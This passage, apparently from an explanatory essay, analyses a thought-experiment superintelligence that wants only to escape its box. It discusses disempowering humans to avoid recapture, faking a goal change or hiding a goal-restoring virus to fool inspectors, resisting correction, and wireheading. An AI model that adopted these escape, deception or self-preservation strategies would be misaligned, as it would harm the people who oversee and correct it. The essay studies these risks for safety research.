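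Gathering resources could also backfire. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a resource may be irrelevant or expensive, or may bring constraints and risks. An escaped machine that bought up data centres would have more backups but would also be easier to notice. This gives it a reason for restraint that a paperclip maximiser lacks, because a paperclip maximiser wants factories to make paperclips. The restraint would last only as long as people were strong enough to act against the machine.

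### Being free of every constraint

A machine might instead want to be free of everything that limits it, including its box, passwords, laws, people who refuse its requests, its need for electricity and the speed of light. Leaving the box would be a small part of its goal, and it would prefer an escape route that also gave it control over other things.

Wanting only to be free of every constraint comes close to wanting power for its own sake. *The Veto Variable* describes power as optionality, meaning that an agent has more power when it could still achieve more of the goals it might have. For most goals, extra options are useful only up to a point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* shows mathematically that if an agent gains new options, keeps all its old ones and gives up nothing else, the best result it can achieve never gets worse but need not get better. Being able to play the violin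 doesn't help a machine that counts sand, but for a machine that wants to be free of every constraint, any new ability is itself a gain.

Anyone who could refuse it something or compete with it would count as a constraint. It would have a reason to disempower people even if it were certain they would never try to recapture it. It could never remove every constraint, because some limits come from physics. This is clearly the most dangerous of the four machines, and the furthest from the original thought experiment, in which the machine has no interest in power.

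The goal of escaping would be hard to specify. Gaining one option often means losing another, as Tarsney's results on power showed, so the designer would have to decide which options matter more. The machine might even come to see its own programming as a constraint.

### Whether it would simply leave

Many people who hear these arguments ask why a superintelligence would bother with us at all. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence has goals incompatible with ours and sees people as a threat, but he still doesn't see why it should exterminate us. He suggests it could negotiate, deter us, make itself indispensable or go somewhere else. Earth holds a tiny share of the matter and energy in the Solar System, so he asks why a machine would risk fighting more than eight billion "territorial primates" for it.

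His suggestion suits the escape-only system better than it suits a paperclip maximiser, which would want the rock for its metal. Being far out in space would also meet the escape-only system's goal of being outside.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, answers the general form of this suggestion by comparing us to chimpanzees. People destroy chimpanzee habitat even though they have plenty of land elsewhere, because they can use both. A machine could likewise take the resources of Earth as well as those of space. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky writes that a machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 0.000000045 per cent of the sunlight by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard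 Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault would have no reason to pay just because he could easily afford it.

These answers are about machines that want as much energy as they can get. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a LessWrong post by Soares, estimates that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. The commenter thinks the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths is about 50 per cent, not 99 per cent. One reason for the risk is that very rapid industrial growth would wreck the human habitat as a side effect. An escape-only machine would want energy only for its own security. A billionth more would add almost nothing to its security, and fighting people for it would be risky.

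Soares gives another reason in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and it applies more strongly to a system that wants only to escape. If people have built one superintelligence, they can probably build another. People couldn't catch a machine that had left the Solar System, but a second superintelligence might. Leaving would reduce the first machine's risk of recapture but not remove the source of that risk, so before leaving it might want to stop people from building powerful AI, or it might leave a copy behind to do so.

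But if nobody knew that the machine had escaped, nobody would be looking for it, and trying to sabotage AI research might give it away. A machine with a long head start might well decide that staying hidden was safer than interfering. Kornetzke is therefore right that extermination doesn't follow from a conflict of goals, but this doesn't show that the machine would leave us alone. The argument from rivals also doesn't apply to a machine that wanted to get out only once, because no later superintelligence could change the fact that it had.

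### Whether peace would be cheaper

People and the machine might also make a deal in which it promises not to harm them and they promise not to hunt it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model from political science in which war is wasteful, so there is normally some bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two sides both want resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning them all in a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each can expect 40 from a war, so both would do better with any division that gave each of them more than 40.

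Goldstein nevertheless thinks that such bargains between people and AI would be unusually likely to fail. The two sides may disagree about who would win a conflict, because AI abilities are hard to measure. They may also have trouble trusting each other if their relative power keeps changing. People couldn't rely on a promise from an escaped machine that might soon be much stronger than they were, and the machine couldn't rely on a promise that a later government with better AI might break.

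This analysis is about AI with roughly human levels of power. Goldstein says it wouldn't apply to a vastly stronger system, any more than it applies to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side risks so little in a conflict. A superintelligence with no serious rivals would probably risk as little in a conflict with humans once it no longer needed their help.

In Mohseni's analysis, an AI that didn't care about people would give them resources only if it would otherwise lose more, either because it needs their help or because they could hurt it in a conflict. People can be as well off as they were before AI only if the share of resources they need is smaller than the sum of those two losses, measured as fractions of what the AI could produce. If people need 20 per cent, and the AI would lose 10 per cent without their help and 5 per cent in a conflict, it would accept no bargain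 that leaves them as well off as before.

But Mohseni also accepts that an AI could leave people alone if it could get what it wanted without taking anything they had. People would then lose nothing if bargaining failed. Matthew Barnett, whose argument Mohseni discusses, goes further and claims that an AI with a bounded goal has little reason to harm people, because it could satisfy them with few resources. Mohseni agrees that this holds if people care only about what they consume. But if they also want to be able to correct the AI, Mohseni says, it has to care about them enough to accept correction.

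A machine that wanted only to stay outside could leave people all their food, land and energy, but it would conflict with them over correction, which would presumably involve getting it back under control. At the least, people would have to give up the power to recapture it or to build something else that could. This would be a serious loss of control over the future, though a much smaller loss than extinction. Whether people lost only that control or were also killed would depend on whether the machine thought it could make itself safe from recapture without killing them.

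### Wanting shutdown instead of freedom

Goldstein and Robinson propose a machine that resembles the escape-only system but would, they argue, be much safer. Its only final goal is to be shut down, whether by itself or by someone else. To get useful work from it, they would put obstacles between it and shutdown, then remove them once it had done what they asked. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the machine became good enough at hacking to be dangerous, it would open the safe and switch itself off.

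In one of their examples, a robot is locked in a room with a clearly marked shutdown button on the other side of the door. If the robot gets out, it presses the button. It wants to leave the room as much as an escape-only system would, but only to reach the button.

Both machines have a bounded goal, one that they can fully achieve, but the shutdown-seeking machine stops existing as an agent when it succeeds, so it can't go on checking. Goldstein and Robinson also borrow an argument from the philosopher René Descartes that a thinking thing can be certain that it exists, so the machine can never wrongly believe that it has shut down. An escape-only machine, however, goes on thinking after it gets out, and it can be wrong about where it is.

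The danger would therefore come mostly before shutdown. A machine that feared it would get only one chance to be switched off might want to disempower people first, so that they couldn't interfere. Goldstein and Robinson reply that it would do better to make a reasonable attempt straight away, and that people who noticed it plotting could simply let it shut down. If people gave in to threats from a machine that wanted to be shut down, they would lose a useful machine, but giving in to one that wanted to escape would release the thing they were afraid of.

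In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) develops the idea and finds several ways it could go wrong. He would put the machine in a strong enclosure with a weaker one inside it. Breaking out of the weaker one would give it access to the shutdown button. But the machine might find a more destructive way to shut down, such as blowing up the world. It might delay shutting down while it rearranged the world to make sure the plan would work, or launch other AI systems to confirm afterwards that it had. And if its goal was only to press the button, and the button didn't switch it off, the 32-paperclip problem would return, because the machine would still be running and might gather resources to make sure it had pressed the button.

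Training could also produce a slightly different goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose makers want it to shut down. It learns to value the steps that lead to shutdown, which gives it a reason to stay on and keep taking them. Similarly, a machine trained to escape might come to value the process of escaping, and so have a reason to go back inside and start again.

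The escape-only system is assumed to want to be outside, which requires it to keep existing. If it wanted only not to be confined, deletion would satisfy it as fully as release, and it would have every reason to help its operators delete it.

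## Whether it would change its own goal

These predictions assume that the machine would keep wanting to be outside. A superintelligence could presumably find the part of its code that holds this goal and rewrite it, and many people expect that it would. Breaking out of a guarded computer is hard, whereas an edit might take a millisecond. The machine could remove its reason to leave by deleting the goal or by changing its utility function so that every outcome scores 1.

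### What the machine really wants

People who raise this objection often argue that a machine can't compare its goal with the world directly. Some part of its code has to take in evidence, check it against the goal and return a result, such as "true" or "false". On this view, the machine's real goal is to get the result "true", and being outside is only one way to get it. A machine that understood its own design would notice that it could get the same result by editing that code.

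The usual reply is that this objection rests on a confusion between a final goal and a means to one. If the machine wanted to be outside only for the sake of the verdict, the verdict was its final goal all along, and its makers failed to give it the one they intended. This is correct as a matter of definition, but it doesn't follow that anyone could build a machine whose final goal is about the world.

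The planning program that chose between persuading an operator and exploiting a software flaw predicts where each action would leave it, then applies *u* to the prediction. If it considers editing *u* so that every outcome scores 1, it predicts that it would then stay in its box. It hasn't made the edit yet, so it applies the old *u* to this prediction and gets 0. Another program might instead predict what number its scoring code will return tomorrow and take whichever action makes that number highest. That program would give the edit a score of 1. Only the second program has a high score as its goal, though both use scores to choose actions.

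### Judging a new goal by the old one

An agent that judges predicted outcomes by its present goal has a reason to keep that goal, as Häggström argued about the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and other writers call it goal preservation. The escape-only system has a 0.7 chance of escaping by persuading an operator. If it changed its goal to counting sand, it might have a 0.05 chance of ending up outside, perhaps because somebody moved it.

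*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes the argument's two conditions explicit. The machine must care only about maximising its utility function, and it must be intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function. A machine that meets both conditions would never choose the action. A machine that failed to foresee the effect could still lose its goal by accident.

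The argument covers only final goals. The escape-only system would still drop an instrumental goal, such as persuading a particular operator, as soon as that operator went on holiday. Bostrom also thinks that for software, keeping a final goal matters more than survival, since a spare copy is useful only if it has the same goal. *The Veto Variable* notes that Gallow, who doubts that instrumental convergence would lead an agent to disempower people, still finds a bias towards preserving desires.

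How long the escape-only system would protect its goal depends on the kind of escape it wanted. If it wanted to stay outside as long as possible, it would have a reason to keep the goal the whole time. If it wanted only to get out once, it would have a reason to keep the goal until it succeeded, and afterwards only in case it was wrong about having succeeded. If it became certain that it had succeeded, it would have no reason to either keep the goal or delete it.

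### When an agent has reason to change

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- Others can see its goals, and a different goal would make a better impression. An agent might adopt keeping its word as a final goal so that others will make deals with it.
- Others have preferences about its goals, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.
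- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the sort of agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of its utility function costs more to store or process than it is worth, because the situations in which that part would matter are so unlikely.

The last two reasons for changing a goal hardly apply to the escape-only system. It wants only to be outside, so it has no wish to become a different sort of agent. Its goal is also just a few words long and takes up almost no memory. The first two could apply while operators are deciding whether to release it, since they might release a machine whose goals they liked.

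Bostrom adds two cases in footnotes. An agent that revises its picture of the world may need to translate its goal into the new terms, as the escape-only system might have to do with "outside". An agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do might adopt the goal of being kind to those agents, because that would be evidence that they had done the same. Bostrom notes that it could get the same result by acting as if it had the new goal, without adopting it.

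People change their final goals more easily than this account suggests. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to love it for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. Bostrom suggests that such a person might already want to care about somebody in this way, or might want to be a parent and accept that this will change their goals.

### Three ways to value the future

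In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised the argument for goal preservation and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, an agent repeatedly acts and observes the result. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can change its utility function in any way at any time, which exaggerates what a real machine could do. Its utility functions score only what happens in the world, so none penalises editing as such.

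Let *h* be the history so far and *a* the action, including any edit. A prime marks how things stand after the action, so *h*′ is the history with the action and its result added. The agent's present utility function is *u*, and *u*′ is the one it will have next. Its present policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, is π, and π′ is its policy after the edit. As before, γ reduces the weight of later events, and E is an average, here over what the agent thinks might happen. *V* is the value of everything that follows. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating *Q*, the value of an action:

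- hedonistic: *Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*′(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π)]
- ignorant: *Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π)]
- realistic: *Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π′)]

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent scores the whole future with its present utility function but assumes that editing itself won't change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but it accounts for how its edits would change its actions.

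A hedonistic agent gets the highest possible total by giving itself a utility function that returns 1 for everything. It then expects 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. An ignorant agent sees no difference between editing itself and leaving itself alone, so it might do either and could damage itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only edits that leave its later versions acting as well as possible by its original utility function. It might speed up its code, for instance.

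Suppose the escape-only system plans to persuade an operator to let it out tomorrow, with a 0.7 chance of success. Tonight it could rewrite its utility function to return 1 for every outcome. The rewritten machine would have no reason to speak to the operator, and would have perhaps a 0.05 chance of getting out by luck. For simplicity, we consider only where the machine is tomorrow evening.

| Type of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
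|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.7 | 1 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 0.7 | 0.7 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.7 | 0.05 | Keep |

The ignorant machine gives rewriting its goal a value of 0.7 because it assumes that it will speak to the operator tomorrow no matter what it does to itself tonight.

So the common objection is correct about hedonistic agents and partly correct about ignorant ones. The escape-only system in the thought experiment is a realistic agent, because it wants to be outside and is intelligent enough to predict what its edits would do. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar result, but for an agent that edits itself only if this strictly increases its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition. Their agent may choose any of the options that tie for the highest expected utility, and its edits will still be harmless by its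 own standard.

"Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's goal. One reader on LessWrong gives the example of a machine that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. While it gathers materials, it could delete the part of its goal about killing if it was sure that killing people would never get it more paperclips. Its behaviour would stay the same if its prediction was right, but people would be relying on that prediction.

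Realistic agents are also hard to correct. If their designers gave them the wrong goal, they will resist any attempt to change it. If the designers meant an agent to refine its goal as it learned, it may edit itself to stop learning. The operators of an escape-only system therefore could not expect it to cooperate if they tried to give it a better goal.

It is less clear what the hedonistic machine would do after its edit. It might not care whether anyone switched it off, or it might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. Everitt and colleagues warn that the second kind of agent could be hard to stop, but they leave open the exact conditions for each outcome. Much seems to depend on how the machine scores being off. If it adds up points only while it is running, it would lose points if someone switched it off or restored its old utility function. If its new function gives 1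 to every future, including those in which it is off, it has no reason to resist either change.

### The delusion box

A machine that leaves its utility function alone might still tamper with the evidence of whether it has met its goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule this out. In their example, an AI plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it rewrite its own goal. A realistic agent wouldn't use the bug, but it might make the chess program report wins that never happened.

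Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward, senses or measure of success instead of achieving the goal in the world. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study it with a "delusion box", an imaginary device that an agent can program to change its observations before it receives them. They ask which of four idealised agents, all based on AIXI, would use the box.

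The reward-seeking agent would use the box, because its reward is part of what it observes and it can set the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. If it expects an average reward of *r* without the box, it will start using the box no later than when it believes the box exists with probability above 1/(2 − *r*). For *r* = 0.7, that is about 0.77.

The goal-seeking agent has a goal that it can reach only once, and it judges from its observations whether it has. It also prefers to succeed sooner, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If a real escape would take ten steps and using a box that fakes the view from outside would take one, faking it is worth 2^9, or 512, times as much as escaping. The machine would therefore try the box as soon as it put the probability that such a box existed above 1 in 512. This halving is very steep, but any agent that judged success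 by its observations and preferred to succeed sooner would have some incentive to take the quicker route.

An agent that wants to predict its observations would also use the box, because it can program the box to show something easy to predict. The exception is an agent that wants to gain knowledge. It learns little from watching its own program's output, so it mostly leaves the box alone.

Ring and Orseau then let the world alter the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. They compare the reward-seeking agent with one whose only task is to survive, meaning to keep its original code. In a simplified case, the only possible change to the reward-seeker's code replaces it with a "simpleton" that sets the box to show a reward of 0. A reward-seeker that knows how its world works will keep the box showing 1 as long as its code is intact. It therefore gets full reward exactly when a survival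 agent would, and behaves the same way. Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case, though they expect it to hold more widely.

### Whether a deluded machine would be safe

If a system that wanted only to escape fooled itself into believing it was outside, its operators might think their problem was over, since the system would have what it wanted without leaving.

A reward-seeker with a sensor that rewarded it for every moment outside would probably still be dangerous after it faked the reward. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, such an agent can still reason and receive information about the world. It would know that it was in a box and that the operators could end its reward by repairing the sensor. Its position would then be much like that of a machine that wanted to stay outside and feared recapture. It might even escape for real, because operators can reach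 a machine in their own laboratory more easily than one hiding elsewhere.

A goal-seeker that judged success by its observations would have to replace its real observations with false ones to believe that it was outside, and it would then be unable to see anyone coming to unplug it. Ring and Orseau expect such an agent either to pursue its goal in the real world or to find a "safe state" first, where it could use the delusion box for long enough. It might make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. How much danger this poses depends on how long the delusion has to last. If the machine only had to see the outside once, it could fake that before anyone had time to interfere, but if it wanted to see the outside for a thousand years, it would have good reason to deal with its operators first.

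Neither description fits a machine whose goal is about the world. Faked observations don't change where such a machine is, so they don't help it achieve its goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* describes agents whose utility functions prevent this kind of self-deception, and Hibbard argues that such agents wouldn't change those functions to start deceiving themselves. Miller and colleagues argue that if a machine tampers with an internal meter that records its progress, people were wrong about its final goal, which was always to raise the number on the meter.

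This supports goal preservation but offers little practical reassurance. If someone trained a machine to escape by rewarding it whenever a sensor detected it outside, the machine might end up wanting to be outside, or it might end up wanting the sensor to respond. Machines with these two goals could behave identically until one of them found out how to reach the sensor.

### The timing problem

Goal preservation also has critics who accept that a new goal might look worse by the standard of the old one. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can abandon its goal without being instrumentally irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines people as instrumentally rational in so far as they adopt suitable means to their ends. Southan and colleagues call this means-rationality and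 distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The case for instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality.

Suppose that on Monday the escape-only system plans to leave on Tuesday, but it drops its goal that night. Until then, it hasn't failed to do anything the plan requires. On Tuesday it does nothing to leave, but it no longer wants to leave. Southan and colleagues conclude that the system never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

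One objection is that the plan required the agent to keep its goal overnight. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational for an agent to deprive itself of means it will need later, as a painter would by throwing away her paint. But they think the case is different when the means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time the failure happens.

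A critic on LessWrong replied with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. According to the critic, she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it. Means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, whether or not one succeeds. At that moment Marian still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses the button.

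The critic seems to be right about an agent that maximises expected utility. On Monday night, the escape-only system compares a 0.7 chance of being outside with a 0.05 chance, using the utility function it has then. Its goal on Tuesday affects the result only by affecting what the system will do.

The timing problem has more force on what philosophers call the wide-scope view of instrumental rationality. On this view, it is irrational to have an end and believe that some means is necessary for it while not intending to take that means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, someone in this position can resolve the conflict by intending the means, dropping the end or giving up the belief. So a man who gives up the violin when he learns how much practice it takes has done nothing irrational. He presumably has other goals he could spend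 the time on, and giving up the violin looks sensible by the standard of those goals. The escape-only system has no other goals, so it would gain nothing by giving up its goal of escaping.

Several readers asked whether the paper had assumed a hedonistic agent, or one that doesn't look ahead. Southan denied both. The paper claims only that abandoning a goal doesn't dissatisfy an agent, not that it satisfies one. This is hard to turn into a rule for making decisions. Suppose a machine has a 0.3 chance of failing to achieve its goal. If it counts only failures to achieve goals it has at the time, it expects 0.3 failures by keeping the goal and none by dropping it, so it should drop every goal it might fail to achieve. If it counts only successes, it expects 0.7 by keeping the goal and none by dropping it, so it should keep the goal. It would need some further rule to treat keeping and dropping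 the goal as equally good. One reader said that, as far as they knew, people had tried and failed to find a satisfactory formula for an AI that was indifferent to changes in its goals.

Whether an agent's goal changes can also depend on how the goal is described. *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, a forum thread, considers an agent whose goal will change at a known date. One commenter replies that such an agent might have the single, unchanging goal of making cups until 2025 and paperclips afterwards. The two descriptions imply different behaviour before the date. If the operators plan to replace the escape goal with sand-counting on Friday, a machine that wants only to be outside will try to stop them. But a machine that wants to be outside until Friday and to count sand from then on has no reason to stop them, and might start preparing to count sand on Thursday.

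Southan says that the paper disputes only the claim that instrumental rationality alone leads agents to preserve their goals. Southan and colleagues don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, and Southan accepts that a superintelligence might keep its goals for other reasons. For example, someone who thinks that murder is wrong has a moral reason not to become a person who wants to commit it, but the convergence thesis isn't supposed to rely on moral facts. The paper therefore matters most for minds that treat their goals only as things they happen to be pursuing. We can't rule out that a real superintelligence would be like that, but the escape-only system isn't, because the thought experiment stipulates that it takes whatever action ranks highest under its present goal.

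### Rewriting a goal to strike a bargain

A machine that judges everything by its present goal can still have good reason to change that goal if others can tell what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this exception, which Omohundro and Bostrom had both noted, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They say that a rational machine should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to serve its current one better. In most cases, this will also require that the machine cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly see what it wants.

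A machine might serve its current goal better by changing that goal than by keeping it and only behaving differently. Miller and colleagues give the example of a villain who has a gun and a scanner that can read people's utility functions. He threatens to shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless you change your utility function. Acting as though you had changed it won't work, because he can check with the scanner.

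In their main story, the programmers of a paperclip-making AI become afraid of it and consider switching it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but they would have no reason to believe the promise, because the AI would break it once it no longer feared them. So the AI rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want, and later adds human flourishing. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

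Operators could make a similar bargain with the escape-only system. Suppose they would probably release it if an inspection showed that it cared about people, so that changing its goal would raise its chance of getting out from 0.7 to 0.95. A machine that wanted only to get out once would lose nothing by agreeing, since it has no use for its goal after it leaves. It could let the operators choose everything it would want from then on. A real change would also give it a better chance of release than a fake one if the inspectors had any chance of detecting the fake and would then keep it confined.

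A machine that wanted to stay outside would have more to lose. Suppose a machine that sincerely cared about people would leave them able to recapture it and could expect 100 years outside, while an impostor could expect 10,000. If the inspectors would catch an impostor half the time, a sincere change is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95 years to the machine and a false one is worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,750, so it would fake the change. To make sincerity the better choice, the inspectors would have to catch more than 99 per cent of impostors. That would be very difficult with a trained network, because its goal isn't written down in a separate place.

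Miller and colleagues also describe a subtler way to cheat, in which the machine really changes its goal but hides a virus in its code that would later restore the old one. The changed machine wouldn't want its old goal back, so it would search itself for a virus, and it might not trust its memory of whether it had planted one. The operators would also worry about a hidden virus, so even a sincere change would be less valuable as a bargaining tool.

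A series of bargains can end badly for the original goal. In another of their examples, a machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants thumbtacks form an alliance and agree to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared standard, the extra thumbtacks would make up for having no paperclips, so they agree. The machine that once wanted only paperclips now wants to get rid of them, although it accepted each change willingly. An escape-only system that came to care about its operators' wishes could end up wanting to stay in its box in the same way. It could protect itself by accepting only changes that also served every earlier goal, but then its partners would have less reason to trust its latest goal.

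A machine also wouldn't want to make itself completely honest. Miller and colleagues imagine one defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they can't tell which it is, they only raid the fields. A machine that couldn't lie would announce that its castle was strong whenever it was, so attackers would know from its silence that the castle was weak. It would lose the castle half the time. A machine that everyone knew could lie would have its fields raided every time, which might be better on average.

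Miller and colleagues use such cases to separate two versions of the orthogonality thesis. Their weak thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in some environment. Their strong thesis is that these pairings are possible in any environment. They think bargaining refutes the strong thesis, because a more intelligent machine would understand bargaining better and so might rewrite its goal when a less intelligent one would not. This strong thesis differs from Arbital's strong form, which concerns how hard it is to build minds with different goals. Bostrom claimed only that the pairings are possible in principle, which is closer to the weak thesis, and he had listed signalling among his exceptions.

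The pressure on machines to change their goals would be greatest if many of similar ability were competing to survive. If each could gain a slight advantage by caring more about being a good ally and less about its original goal, and they couldn't agree to limit this, the survivors might end up with almost the same utility function. A machine far more powerful than anyone else wouldn't need to care how others treat it, so it would have no reason to give up its goal in exchange for better treatment.

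An escape-only system would have something to gain by changing its goal to suit its operators while they controlled the exit. This incentive would largely disappear if it got out and became stronger than everyone else, so people would have their best chance of bargaining over its goal before they released it. Miller and colleagues suggest that one incentive might remain, because a machine that came to dominate the Solar System might expect to meet its equals elsewhere in the universe. It might treat life on Earth with some care because those equals could learn about its goals from that treatment.

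## Whether it would make itself more capable

A machine that protects its final goal could still change the rest of itself. It might speed up its code, study psychology or learn to plan further ahead, and still want only to escape. Its present goal gives it a reason to make these improvements, even though the same goal nearly always gives it a reason not to change what it wants.

A programmer could improve the small planning program's model of the world without changing its goal. A trained neural network doesn't store the two separately, so training that made it a better hacker might also change what it wanted. Much of the dispute about self-improvement concerns how much weight an AI should give this risk.

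### What more intelligence is worth

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, traces to this the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one still. Bostrom gives the usual reason to expect an AI to improve itself, which is that better reasoning leads to better decisions, so more intelligence would help with most final goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also lists self-improvement among the means that would serve almost any goal.

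Bostrom mentions a standard way to put a number on one part of this, the value of information. It is the difference between what an agent can expect if it decides as well as possible with the information and what it can expect without it. Suppose the escape-only system gets a single attempt, and persuasion always works on a gullible operator and never on a wary one. The system thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she is gullible. If it could find out first, it would persuade a gullible operator and use the software flaw, which works with probability 0.4, when faced with a wary one. Its chance of getting out would rise from 0.7 to

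0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82,

so the information is worth 0.12. If somebody had already fixed the flaw, the system would try persuasion whatever it learned about her, and the information would be worth nothing.

In models like this, information never hurts, because they leave out the resources needed to get it. Bostrom points out that learning takes time and effort, and that knowledge and intelligence take up memory and processing power. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and some agents may even want to stay ignorant of certain facts. His best example of an agent with more intelligence than it needs is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself there permanently. It then has less use for complex information processing, so it digests part of its own brain.

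He thinks enhancement would be enormously valuable in at least one special case, where an agent has a fairly unbounded goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, able to shape the future as it likes. A machine that wants to stay outside for as long as possible has a fairly unbounded goal. One that wants only to get out once is much more like the sea squirt, which has little use for its brain after it settles on a rock.

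### An AI's own alignment problem

The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks an AI could have a stronger reason than cost to leave itself alone. Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that made it, in the same way that it would threaten people. His argument has five premises:

1. A more capable system need not share its creator's goal.
2. Whatever its goal, it would tend to seek survival and resources, possibly at its creator's expense.
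3. Giving it the right goal is about as hard for an AI as for people.
4. An AI will understand this danger before it can improve itself, and will be able to improve itself before it can do so safely.
5. AIs that want to hold back will be able to keep one another from going ahead.

Salib posted *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* as a working paper in May 2023 and published a version in the online magazine Lawfare a year later. The Institute for Law & AI reposted the paper in 2026, but that copy is still dated May 2024 and marks no revisions. The substantive changes came in the 2024 version. Readers of a shorter version on the Alignment Forum had asked why an AI would build a successor when it could just improve itself, and the 2024 text discusses an AI that alters its own code. It also softens a prediction about how AI would progress.

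The first two premises are the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. These are usually used to argue that a more capable AI could endanger people, but here it endangers another AI. Salib imagines a paperclip maximiser that builds a stronger machine to collect the world's steel, and realises its mistake when the new machine starts taking apart the maximiser's own hardware.

An AI could copy its goal into its successor, which people can't do, but the successor might still be a rival. Suppose the AI's programmers reward it only for the paperclips it makes itself. A successor with a copy of that rule would want to make its own paperclips, and the two would compete for metal. The AI could avoid this by having both systems share one reward, or by retraining itself. Salib replies that a trained system may not want what its training rewarded. An AI that earned its rewards by bending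 wire might come to value bending for its own sake. A stronger version could discover that casting paperclips is more efficient, and come to value casting. The original would regard that version as a dangerous failure, even though it would make more paperclips.

In small-scale experiments, researchers have seen AIs learn a different goal from the one intended, which they call goal misgeneralisation. In one that Salib describes, they trained an AI to open chests with keys in a setting where chests always outnumbered keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it gathered all the keys anyway, before opening the last chest. An AI that had learned such a goal couldn't easily copy it into a new system, because the goal would be spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

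The wish to be outside raises a further difficulty, because it refers to the machine that has it. A successor that wanted *itself* outside might leave the original in the box. Salib sets aside puzzles about whether an altered AI is still the same one, since for his purposes only the goal has to survive. The escape-only system can't do that as easily, because before it rewrites itself, it needs to know whether the result would still count as "it".

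Salib infers the order in which these abilities appear from how they overlap. To see the danger, an AI must know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must know this and also be an expert in machine learning. Building a capable AI that shares its maker's goal is harder still, because few ways of building a capable AI would produce one that does. People show the same pattern, since most can follow the argument, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. On the forum, Salib predicted that progress would level off once AI reached average human ability. The 2024 version says that progress will level off there "at least if AIs have their way".

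So far, AI systems have mostly not been asked whether they want to build more capable ones. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models write more than 80 per cent of the code it merges. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so without further help, and when he asked for a better model, it tried many improvements. The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it and hardly a threat to it. Still, Salib found that even GPT-4 could explain why an AI should fear a stronger one, and much more capable systems now help to build their successors when people tell them to. This doesn't refute Salib, who is writing about AIs that pursue goals of their own. But it means that any plateau in capability would depend on AIs being both unwilling to build stronger ones and able to refuse.

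### Ways round the problem

An AI that knew how to pass on its goal would have no reason to fear improving itself. Salib accepts this, and also that a superhuman AI, if people built one directly, would probably solve alignment before they did. This matters here because the escape-only system is a superintelligence from the start. Salib's plateau in self-improvement applies to machines at about the human level, which would find alignment as hard as we do.

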